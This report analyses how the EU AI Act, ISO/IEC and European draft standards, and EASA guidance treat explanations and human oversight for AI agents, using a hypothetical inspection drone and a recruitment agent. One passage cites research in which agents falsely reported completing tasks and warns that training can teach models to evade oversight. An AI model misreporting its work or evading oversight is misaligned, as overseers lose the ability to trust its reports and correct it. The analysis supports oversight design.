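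None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, lists the late arrival of harmonised standards among the reasons for the delay. Systems on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines give this date as 2 August 2026, following the Act's original text. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

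### What the provider must tell the deployer

The Omnibus changed the dates but not the wording of the two main articles, 13 and 14. The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 14*, which give the text as of 27 July 2026, show no amendments.

Article 13 is about information for the deployer. Paragraph 1 is a rule about design. The system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Paragraph 3 lists what the instructions for use must contain, and three of its items concern explanation:

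- Point (b)(iv) covers, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities and characteristics for providing information that is relevant to explaining its output.
- Point (b)(vii) covers, again "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Point (d) covers the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

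The deployer receives the instructions before the system starts work, so they cannot explain a particular decision as it happens. The instructions for Drone 3 might explain that it diverts whenever it predicts a charge below 10% on arrival, and that its predictions are less accurate in cold weather. An operator who has read them and sees a live prediction of 3% can easily work out why the drone is diverting. If a system's rules are simple and stable, good instructions and a good display can give the operator much of the information that a live explanation would. They help much less with a learned model that weighs 20 inputs differently in each case.

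Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory text, describes the aim as helping deployers understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are. It also recommends including illustrative examples in the instructions. This information is mostly about the system in general, so it is more useful to a company choosing a product than to an employee judging one decision.

### What the overseer must be able to do

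Article 14 comes closer to the operator's situation. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their human-machine interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be in a position to do. Applied to Drone 3, the list would mean something like this:

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What Drone 3's operator would need |
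|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Training before the flight, and live readings of charge, position and route |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Training that includes cases in which the drone was wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available | A way to tell what the diversion is based on |
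| (d) | Decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the output | A veto, and enough information to judge when to use it |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop command that makes the drone hover or land |

Point (c) is the closest the Act comes to requiring live explanation. The word "correctly" also implies that the explanation must be faithful, since an operator who is shown the wrong reason for a diversion, such as wind instead of battery charge, will misinterpret the diversion.

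Point (d) may matter just as much. A veto that covers "any particular situation" is of little use to an operator who knows only how the drone behaves on average. The Act doesn't say so explicitly, but to decide whether to veto this diversion, the operator needs information about the diversion itself.

Recital 73 supports that reading. It describes mechanisms to guide and inform the overseer in deciding whether, when and how to intervene. A short message before Drone 3 commits to an action would fit this description well. But recitals only help interpret the articles and create no duties of their own, and this one applies only "as appropriate".

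### How far the qualifiers reach

Providers could use several phrases in these articles to argue that they owe less, but the phrases differ in how much they excuse.

The phrase "where applicable" limits the two items in Article 13(3)(b). If a system has no features that help to explain its output, its provider has nothing to describe under point (iv), and that point does not require the provider to build any. Article 13(1) does not contain the phrase, so a provider that can leave an item out of the instructions must still make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The words "sufficiently" and "appropriate type and degree of transparency" limit that duty more softly.

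The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to every item listed in Article 14(4). Nannini and colleagues read it as meaning that the Act does not always require a person to intervene before an agent acts. In their view, this depends on the provider's risk assessment, and intervention is necessary when an action's irreversibility or effect on fundamental rights leaves an unacceptable risk. The phrase can also increase the provider's burden, because Article 14(3) requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A status light alone is therefore harder to justify as proportionate when the provider lets an agent do more without approval.

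Point (c) requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, and it mentions interpretation tools only as an example of how to achieve this. A provider whose system is simple enough may not need a tool. If nobody can interpret the system's output unaided, the provider can't rely on the words "for example" to avoid the requirement, though it could still argue that full interpretation would be disproportionate.

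Neither article sets a time limit or requires a reason for each decision. Article 14(5) does require a human check before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system. At least two competent people must separately verify the match, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses, but the system is not required to explain it.

Any deadline for Drone 3's explanation would have to come from the word "effectively". If the operator has 20 seconds to veto and the explanation takes 30 to appear, it arguably comes too late to contribute to effective oversight. This argument is reasonable, but no court has had to rule on it because the duties do not apply yet.

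### Logs and the deployer's part

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, including by helping to identify risky situations and monitor the system after its sale. Under Article 13(3)(f), the system's instructions should also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

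The Act does not specify which events most systems must record. A log of Drone 3's position, battery readings and commands might well comply, even without the landing sites the planner rejected and the message on the operator's screen, which an investigator would need. Nannini and colleagues argue, however, that a provider can show that oversight took place only by recording each notification, the person's decision and reasons, and the outcome.

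Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Even if the provider designs explanations well, the deployer can easily assign an operator too many systems to have time to read them. An operator who can read an explanation in 6 seconds while supervising four drones may not read it at all while supervising forty. Article 26 requires deployers to give the people who oversee a system the necessary support, which gives a regulator some basis for objecting to such a workload, but it sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee.

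### Explanations for people affected by a decision

The clearest rights to an explanation in EU law belong to people affected by a decision rather than to the system's operators. Under Article 86, an affected person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision is based on the output of a system used for a purpose listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure is the only listed area that Article 86 excludes, so a household whose electricity an agent cuts off has no claim under it.

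The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a similar right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the information has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

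The credit agency had relied on trade secrecy. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, writes that such claims have restricted people's rights to information about automated decisions, and that even a simple decision tree is a black box to outsiders if its owner keeps it secret. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Söderlund finds a comparable arrangement in the AI Act, which gives oversight bodies wide access to information about AI systems under a duty of confidentiality.

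These are rights to an explanation after the event, and the GDPR normally gives a company up to a month to reply. They show that EU lawmakers can create an explicit right to an explanation, but the Act gives no equally explicit right to the person overseeing the system.

### Must providers supply explanation methods?

Scholars have debated whether Articles 13 and 14 oblige providers to use interpretable models or post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the articles do not, and that the Act relies mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight.

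*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) develops this position for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Schnurr distinguishes understanding how a system works in general from understanding why it produced a particular output. He argues that general information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can usually satisfy the Act, because it lets people infer a good deal about individual outputs. Providers could extend model cards, which are short documents describing a model's intended uses, training data and test results, to cover the whole system.

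The Act's text gives good support for this view. It names no explanation method, often uses words such as "appropriate", and creates an express right to explanation in Article 86. Schnurr's practical argument may be even stronger. He argues that interpretable models are often less accurate and that post-hoc explanations can be wrong in ways that matter. He cites experiments in which explanations changed how people made later decisions as well as the one explained, so a misleading explanation can do lasting harm. A legal duty to show some explanation could easily fill operators' screens with plausible but unfaithful ones. Schnurr suggests that stating the system's uncertainty may sometimes reduce risk more than explaining its output. Drone 3's operator, for example, might learn more from "predicted charge 3%, give or take 2 points" than from a list of SHAP values.

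The argument that documentation alone is not enough starts with Article 13(1), which requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, as well as to document it. If deployers can't interpret an output after reading excellent documentation, the provider has not met that duty. Article 13(3)(d) also refers to technical measures "put in place" to facilitate interpretation, which suggests that lawmakers expected such measures to exist. Article 14(4)(c) and (d) concern the system's actual output and particular situations, which general information doesn't address very well.

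The drafting history supports both sides. Panigutti and colleagues analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, whose Article 13 lacked the two items on explaining and interpreting output, so their conclusion may understate what the final Act requires. But the final Act also weakened the wording on available interpretation tools, which overseers were to take into account "in particular" under the proposal and only "for example" under the Act.

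As an exception, Schnurr accepts that guidelines or standards for a particular field may require interpretable models or post-hoc methods where only an explanation of individual outputs can reduce a risk. This narrows the disagreement to what providers must do by default and who has to show that more is needed.

The Act is probably best read as requiring a result and leaving the method open, so no provider has to use SHAP, for example. But if an overseer can't correctly interpret an agent's decisions without knowing the reasons for them, and the risks are serious, the provider will have trouble showing that documentation alone is enough. This will often be the case for agents, because an agent can take the same action for different reasons at different times. Nannini and colleagues lean toward the same view. They think Article 14 requires providers of agents to document the kind of reasoning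 the agent uses, including its planning and choice of tools, and the consequences of both performing and not performing an action. Drone 3's operator needs to know the consequences of not performing an action before vetoing it.

### A recruitment agent under the Act

Suppose an employer sets up a general-purpose agent to screen CVs, rank applicants, book interviews and send rejections, with one recruiter overseeing it. Recruitment is a listed use, and the employer built the agent for it, so the employer is probably both provider and deployer. By 4 pm the agent has ranked 50 applicants. It plans to invite the top ten and email rejections to the other 40 at 5 pm.

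Under Article 13, the instructions given to the recruiter should state how accurate the agent's rankings are and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They might include a warning that the agent tends to undervalue foreign qualifications. Under Article 14, the recruiter must be able to change the ranking, block the rejections and stop the agent. The agent must log events as it works, and the employer must give the recruiter the training and authority to overrule the agent.

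If general documentation satisfies the Act, the recruiter sees that an applicant is in 38th place, remembers the warning about foreign qualifications, and has to read the CV to find out whether it applies. If the Act requires more, the screen should also show the agent's actual reason, for instance that it found no recognised engineering degree. The recruiter could then spot the mistake in seconds and check the other 39 rejections for it.

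Timing matters even without a statutory deadline, because the recruiter cannot unsend a rejection. Nannini and colleagues argue that review after the fact is not enough for irreversible actions, including emails to third parties, if those actions leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They recommend a confirmation prompt before such actions. To avoid bottlenecks, they propose that the software pause only the steps that depend on the one under review, so the agent could keep booking interviews while the recruiter checked the rejections.

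A rejected applicant may later have a right to an explanation under Article 86. Unless the agent recorded its actual reasons when it made the decision, the employer will have to reconstruct them.

The recruiter has an hour, and could safely take a day. Most of the uses in Annex III allow similar time because they concern decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a school place. Critical infrastructure is the main listed area in which an overseer may have only seconds, and the same articles apply there with the same wording.

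### When an agent acts too often to check

Article 14 is harder to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of small actions a day. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Having a person approve each one would defeat the agent's purpose. A review of overall patterns may come too late, for example after the agent has declined so many meetings with a student that the student has lost all supervision.

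Their solution is to move much of the oversight to before and after the agent's work. The research leader sets rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. Afterwards, the leader inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the rules. They argue that this is compatible with Article 14. An assistant like this one would not normally be high-risk, but a recruitment agent could work in the same way.

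The approach would greatly reduce the number of live explanations an operator has to read, since the agent would interrupt only when it met one of the conditions. It can't replace them entirely, because Article 14(4)(d) and (e) still require that a person can override or stop the system, and Baum and colleagues present advance rules as a complement to intervention. The remaining explanations would matter more, as they would concern cases the rules did not settle.

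An overseer also needs a way to check what the agent reports. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. They also warn that training can teach a model to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this, and conclude that providers need controls outside the model. The same reasoning applies to explanations. A recruiter who relies only on the agent's messages cannot tell a faithful report from a false one, so the display should also draw on the email server's records.

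Agents that change during use create a further problem for Article 13. The provider writes the instructions for the system it has tested, but an agent with persistent memory can gradually develop behaviours that nobody has assessed. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its provider has no way to trace this drift. The operator, meanwhile, may be interpreting what the agent does today using instructions that describe how it behaved months ago.

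## What do the ISO/IEC documents ask for?

The AI Act does not prescribe a method for making a system's decisions understandable, so providers tend to look for one in technical standards. A joint committee of ISO and IEC writes the main international standards on AI, and the two bodies published a specification on explainability in 2025. These documents require little. The specification describes many ways to explain an AI system but has no heading on how quickly an explanation should arrive. For Drone 3's operator, the most relevant text is a European draft on human oversight, which has a clause on reaction time.

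### Reports, specifications and standards

A technical report (TR) only informs. It might survey a field or collect examples, and it contains no requirements.

A technical specification (TS) is a normative document, so it can contain requirements, but it covers a subject that the committee considers too unsettled for a full standard. The committee normally reviews it after three years and decides whether to keep it, withdraw it or develop it into a standard.

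An international standard needs wider agreement and can set requirements, which use the word "shall". But some standards contain only recommendations, so the label "international standard" doesn't show how much a company would have to do.

None of these documents is binding by itself, and ISO/IEC refer readers of the specification to an explanation of "the voluntary nature of standards". A law or a contract can make one binding. For example, the electricity company that buys Drone 3 could use the purchase contract to require the manufacturer to follow a standard. But this helps the operator only if the standard sets a specific requirement that the drone could fail to meet.

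### The specification on explainability

ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of TS 6254 in September 2025. Its introduction offers practical help with regulatory requirements, whether a regulation uses the word "explainability", "interpretability" or "transparency". However, its scope clause covers description and guidance and does not mention requirements, so a contract that only required Drone 3's manufacturer to follow TS 6254 would achieve little.

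In about three pages, the specification sets out the objectives of ten groups of stakeholders, including users, developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the people affected by a system's decisions. Drone 3's operator is a user, and the owner of the damaged car is a subject. The introduction's example of a user objective is deciding how far to rely on a system by uncovering possible bias or unfairness. Someone could make that judgement in the week before a flight, but it is a different task from deciding whether to veto one diversion.

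The next part follows a system from inception to retirement. It treats the software that produces explanations as a separate component, which a company has to develop, evaluate and deploy. This is useful for Drone 3, because a manufacturer that tests the planner thoroughly may never test the messages. The discussion of evaluating this component takes up about two pages. In the contents list, deployment, operation, continuous validation and re-evaluation all start on page 14 (ISO/IEC, 2025), so operation and monitoring, the stage at which an operator needs a live explanation, gets less than a page.

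A third part classifies explanations by their properties. Some properties describe the need, such as the audience's expertise and how complete and deep the explanation should be. Others describe the form, which can be numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based or interactive. The classification also covers technical constraints, including how much access to the model a method needs and what kind of display it requires.

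A buyer can turn these properties into questions for a supplier. For Drone 3, the audience is a trained operator, the content is the main reason and the best alternative, and the form is about 24 words of text. The buyer would have to add a question about how many seconds the operator gets.

The catalogue of methods is the longest part, at about 24 pages. Post-hoc methods take up roughly nine of them, and models that are interpretable by design about seven. Three pages cover empirical analysis, such as studying a system's errors or removing part of it to see what changes. Another four cover systems whose architecture makes them easier to explain. Some of these output a rationale with each decision, which makes them relevant to live explanation, although the rationale can still be unfaithful to how the system made the decision.

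#### Timing, interaction and sequences of actions

No heading in TS 6254 mentions timing, response time or deadlines. The specification lists "interactive exploration tools" as one form of explanation, but these suit a developer who has a few hours better than an operator who has time for one short question at most.

Coverage of sequences of actions is harder to find. The catalogue lists "multi-step processing" under methods that rely on a system's architecture, but the stages by which software processes an input are different from a plan of future actions. No heading mentions planning, agents or policies learned by trial and error. The public draft, which ISO/IEC circulated for comment in March 2025, defines a decision as something the system produces "based on a given input". This definition suits a model that scores a single loan application more than it suits a drone in mid-flight.

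The same draft also defines a broader term, behaviour, as any observable effect of a decision process. Its examples include preferences among options, a relationship among several decisions, and future decisions. Under this definition, explaining why Drone 3 passed over one site and then diverted to another would count as explaining its behaviour. The published definition of explainability concerns the reasons for a system's "behaviour", so it would then cover sequences of actions too. The concept is therefore probably broad enough for agents, although the catalogue has no heading for methods designed for them.

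#### Definitions in the draft

The definitions of decision and behaviour come from the draft, which carries a warning that it may change without notice. Its structure changed very little before publication. The headings are almost identical, and the published definition of explainability refers to "AI system" and "behaviour" by the same entry numbers as the draft. The definitions were therefore probably kept, but anyone putting one in a contract should use the published edition's wording.

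Several of the draft's terms are useful for judging a live explanation. For example, "outcomes" are the options a system considers before it chooses, which include the landing sites that Drone 3 rejected. The draft's list of abbreviations also includes the "contrastive explanations method". This method explains a single prediction of a classifier by finding which features had to be present and which had to be absent, so despite its name, it would not tell the operator why the planner rejected site A.

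"Simulatability" is people's ability to apply the stated criteria in their heads and get the system's output. The message about Drone 3's charge supports this well, because an operator who reads that the predicted charge is 3% and the minimum is 10% can work out that the drone will divert.

"Behavioural accuracy" is easier to misuse. It measures how well the results implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Suppose Drone 3 diverted on 40 of 100 flights, all with low charge and strong wind, and did not divert on the other 60, all with high charge and light wind. A screen that explained every decision by the wind would match all 100 decisions, even if the planner never used the wind. A supplier could truthfully report 100% behavioural accuracy for an unfaithful explanation. The mistake would show only on flights where the charge and the wind pointed to different decisions,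 such as one with low charge and light wind. A buyer should therefore ask for tests in which the possible causes vary separately.

The draft is also slightly inconsistent. One of its aims for explainability is to ensure that a system took a decision "for the right reasons", but it also accepts a mere justification as an explanation, and a justification cannot show that the system did so.

An annex on concerns and limitations may contain some of the draft's best guidance for designers of operators' screens. It lists confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload as separate problems. The published edition has an annex with the same title, but that annex is informative, meaning it contains no requirements.

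The note to the published definition of explainability may matter more to operators than any of these terms. In it, explainability methods include those that enable people to reach an interpretation, as well as those that produce explanations. The draft adds that a person can interpret a system directly from observation. A display showing Drone 3's predicted charge at each site beside the 10% minimum could therefore count as an explainability method, even without a sentence giving the reason. An operator with three other drones in the air might well prefer such a display.

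### Other ISO/IEC documents

In July 2026, the joint AI committee had 44 published documents and 48 under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité. Six of the committee's subjects matter most for operators.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24028:2020 | Trustworthiness | Published report |
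| 22989:2022 | Concepts and terminology | Published standard |
| 12792:2025 | Taxonomy of transparency | Published standard |
| TS 8200:2024 | Controllability | Published specification |
| TR 5469:2024 | Functional safety | Published report; its successor, the TS 22440 series, was under development in July 2026 |
| 42105 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |

TR 24028 surveys ways to establish trust in AI systems, including transparency, explainability and controllability, but does not set levels of trustworthiness. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, a definition that the draft of TS 6254 adapts. Verifiability is useful to an operator because a message that Drone 3 is diverting "for safety reasons" gives them nothing to check, while they can at least compare a predicted charge of 3% with the battery reading.

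ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability in terms of the important factors that influence a system's results. A ranked list of SHAP values would fit that definition if people could understand it. TS 6254 is somewhat more demanding because it asks for reasons, which a list of factors may not supply. ISO/IEC 22989 also defines transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system to relevant stakeholders. Its examples include features, limitations, design choices and data sources, most of which a supplier can describe in a manual before the system is first used.

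*Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), from Germany's national standards body DIN, explains that ISO/IEC 12792 defines the pieces of information that different stakeholders may need and how each serves their objectives. With a shared list, the electricity company could compare what two drone manufacturers disclose without first checking whether they use terms the same way.

TS 8200 deals with a person's ability to take control of a system. It covers how a controller observes the system's state, how control passes between system and person, how much time and other resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during it. This is closer to the operator's problem than most of TS 6254, because a veto is of little use if taking over Drone 3 takes so long that the drone no longer has the charge to reach either site.

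TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering that keeps equipment safe when something fails. In one arrangement it discusses, AI controls the equipment while a conventional safety function guards against its mistakes. On Drone 3, a simple program could force a landing whenever the charge fell below a fixed limit, whatever the planner or the operator had decided. An operator misled by a message about the wind could still veto the diversion, but the drone would land before its battery ran out. The safety of the flight would therefore depend less on the operator understanding the message correctly.

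Standard 42105 will give guidance on human oversight. *ETUC's Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter (2026)*, from the European Trade Union Confederation, describes the standard's subject as human control and monitoring of AI systems, and reports that a ballot on the draft ran until February 2026. The newsletter also lists projects on human-machine teaming, including a collection of use cases and a proposed standard with requirements for organisations. These projects may eventually cover in more detail how a person and an agent share work during operation.

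### Why ISO/IEC documents give no presumption of conformity

Following an ISO/IEC document does not by itself make a provider compliant with the AI Act. The Act gives special legal status only to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and it is up to the authorities to prove otherwise.

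The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee drafts them, national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks the published text against the Act before citing it. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. Such an annex would be hard to write for TS 6254, because a catalogue of methods contains few obligations to map.

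European standards can refer to international ones or adopt them whole, and the Commission prefers to build on international standards where they match the law. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, but in the Commission's view its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. ETUC reports that CEN and CENELEC proposed to adopt 42001 as a European standard anyway, with no intention of having it harmonised. Even if adopted, the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Act unless it is cited in the Official Journal.

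The Commission instead requested a new quality management standard, EN 18286. Its first public enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026, brought 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which concerns the provider's organisation. Complying with the standard gives a provider no presumption that an overseer can interpret the system's output.

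ISO/IEC 24970, on recording events in AI systems, is a joint international and European project. ETUC expects it to support at least part of Article 12 of the EU AI Act if the Commission approves it. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date.

Documents that are not harmonised standards can still be useful as evidence. A provider could cite TS 6254 in its technical documentation to justify its choice of method, and an authority might find this persuasive. But the provider would have to argue that the method complies, whereas a harmonised standard would put the burden on the authority.

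### The European drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight

Until early 2026, one European draft, prEN 18229-1 ("pr" marks a draft), covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. ETUC report that the working group sent this combined version to the Commission before launching the public enquiry. The committee then divided it. In March, transparency and human oversight shared a separate part, as shown in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body. By July, each had its own part. CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) explains that a committee may make such changes if it can justify them.

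Older descriptions can therefore mislead. A page from VDE, a German engineering association, still lists prEN 18229-1 as the future standard on oversight. That standard now covers only logging, while prEN 18229-2 covers transparency and prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight.

#### Logging

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) went to public enquiry in May. It sets requirements for deciding which events a system should log, reassessing that choice over time, and storing and protecting the records. It groups the events by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, spotting substantial modifications and helping the deployer monitor the system. For some of its requirements, the draft relies on three other documents, which include the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 but not TS 6254.

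Drone 3's message and the operator's response would fit best among the events that help the deployer monitor the system, but the only heading that expressly names the people involved in reviewing an output concerns remote biometric identification. A manufacturer that wants to be able to reconstruct a veto should choose on its own initiative to log the message, the time it appeared and what the operator did.

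#### Transparency

The draft on transparency will contain terminology, requirements and guidance, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts. Like the other two parts, it applies to every sector and is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will probably help with general information for deployers, but a standard for all sectors can hardly set one time limit for both a recruiter with an hour and an operator with 20 seconds.

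#### Human oversight

The draft on human oversight comes closest to meeting the operator's needs. In its contents list (DIN, 2026), a clause called "Reaction timeframe" appears in the part on risk management, which suggests that providers would work out the time available for each risk, since no single number could suit every system. For Drone 3, the manufacturer would have to check whether an operator can notice, read and decide within the 20 seconds.

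Two neighbouring clauses deal with cases in which the operator cannot intervene in time. One covers situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and the other covers "overload and conflict". For example, an operator with four drones might manage one diversion in 20 seconds but not two at once. A manufacturer that tests only one drone with one attentive operator would miss this problem.

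The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Oversight of drone 3 relies mainly on an alert, although the operator also watches the drone's position and charge. Retrospective review alone could not save a drone that had run out of charge. A separate clause covers the specification of notifications that the deployer sets up itself. That clause could matter to the electricity company if it sends all four drones' messages to a control-room screen that the manufacturer never tested.

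Other clauses correspond closely to Article 14. They cover awareness of automation bias and testing for it, support for interpreting outputs, and functions to disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. Interpretation support and training material together take up about a page of the draft, and the intervention functions take up about two. This difference is understandable, since engineers can test a stop command much more easily than an operator's understanding.

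DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and its enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a standard with a positive enquiry skip the final formal vote, with the comments held over for the next version. This saves time, but a weakness that commenters found in the clause on reaction time could remain in the first edition.

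EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, the standard on human oversight would arrive around June 2027, about five months before the Act's duties begin for the uses in Annex III. Providers designing operators' screens today have only the draft to work from.

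## Which rules say what an operator must be told, and when?

Three documents deal more directly with operators than the AI Act or the ISO/IEC specification on explainability does. EASA's concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for the content and timing of explanations to people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. An IEEE standard defines testable levels of transparency, including functions for asking a robot questions. The EU's Machinery Regulation calls for certain machines to communicate their planned actions to operators, along with the reasons for those actions.

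These documents differ in legal force. The Machinery Regulation is binding law, but under its 2023 text it applies only from January 2027. EASA's paper is guidance, which the agency is now turning into rules. The IEEE standard is voluntary.

### EASA's concept paper

EASA published Issue 02 of the paper in March 2024. It covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2), and it is written for the "applicant", the company seeking approval for a system. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Meeting them does not guarantee approval, but EASA may refer to them in the formal documents of a certification project.

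The paper divides its objectives by audience. Nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover "development and post-ops" explainability for engineers, certifiers and safety investigators. Another ten, EXP-10 to EXP-19, cover "operational" explainability for the end user. A company may use the same technique for both. EASA mentions saliency maps and local approximations (the family that includes LIME) as methods for developers that could also help meet the operational objectives.

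EXP-09 connects the two kinds because it covers both the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does. After an accident, the data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when communication between person and system got worse. This may require recording what the end user did at the workstation, for instance with images. A manufacturer that followed EXP-09 for Drone 3 would probably have to keep the message and the operator's response, which the AI Act's article on logging does not expressly require.

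Under EXP-10, the first of the operational objectives, the company determines the need for an explanation of each output relevant to the end user's tasks. Drone 3's operator needs a reason for a change of landing site, but probably not for every small correction to its heading. Doing this carefully can keep many messages off the operator's screen.

#### Five attributes of an explanation

EASA proposes five attributes to make explainability measurable: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

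Understandability (EXP-11) means the explanation is clear and unambiguous. The end user should perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it. "Energy margin low" might not meet this requirement if some operators thought it referred to the drone's speed and height and others to its battery.

Relevance (EXP-12) is the most useful attribute for someone with a veto. An explanation is relevant if the person who receives it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six things it might contain:

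- the goal behind the action
- the assumptions and context used in training the system
- the reasoning in this case, either as a logical sequence or as the weight of each factor
- the elements of the situation that the system took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data

EASA compares the last item to two pilots' need to know that they are using the same weather data. Similarly, an operator who knows that one of Drone 3's two battery sensors is faulty needs to know which sensor the 3% prediction was based on.

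EASA's list, which it presents only as a first set of examples, omits rejected alternatives and their predicted results. A separate objective on teamwork, HF-05, includes them for situations where the system disagrees with the end user's plan. The system should then propose alternatives, describe their outcomes in terms such as time, workload and distance flown, and make the underlying reasons available. Drone 3's operator needs the same comparison when the operator disagrees with the system's plan.

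The level of abstraction (EXP-13), meaning the amount of detail in an explanation, should depend on the task, the situation, the end user's expertise and the general trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and someone under time pressure needs a concise explanation. EASA also suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may ask for more. Following these preferences is risky, because an operator who trusts Drone 3 too much would receive the shortest explanations and have the fewest chances to discover the mistake.

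Where a system can be customised, EXP-14 lets end users adjust the level of detail. The designer can also set a default, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits fixed in advance. An operator with four drones would have to choose the setting before take-off, since changing it during a diversion would leave less time for reading.

EASA has two objectives for timeliness. Under EXP-15, the company defines when an explanation will be available, considering how urgent the situation is, what the end user needs and how the timing affects the operation. EASA lets the company choose the number of seconds. Under EXP-16, the end user can request an explanation or more detail when needed.

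The paper gives the least detail on validity (EXP-17), the attribute closest to faithfulness. The company should ensure that each specified explanation is valid, but EASA suggests ways to meet the objective, called anticipated means of compliance, only for the other four attributes. A company could therefore follow all the detailed advice on wording, content and timing and still have no method for checking that the wind message on Drone 3's screen gives the real reason for the diversion.

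A British air traffic control project has tried to apply these objectives. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents do the work of controllers and must show their plans. The simulation can turn those plans into the kind of strips that controllers use, so human assessors can read them in a familiar form. The project relies on these assessments to establish validity under EXP-17. Because the strips come from the agent's own plan, assessors can compare what the agent intends with what it then does. Judging from outside whether a stated reason produced the plan is much harder.

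#### Confidence and unsafe conditions

The last two operational objectives deal with the system's limits. EASA wants each system to indicate the confidence level of its output and to monitor whether conditions are still within its operational design domain, the range in which the company guarantees its performance. Under EXP-18, the end user's training and instructions should include procedures for handling the monitoring results. Under EXP-19, the end user should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

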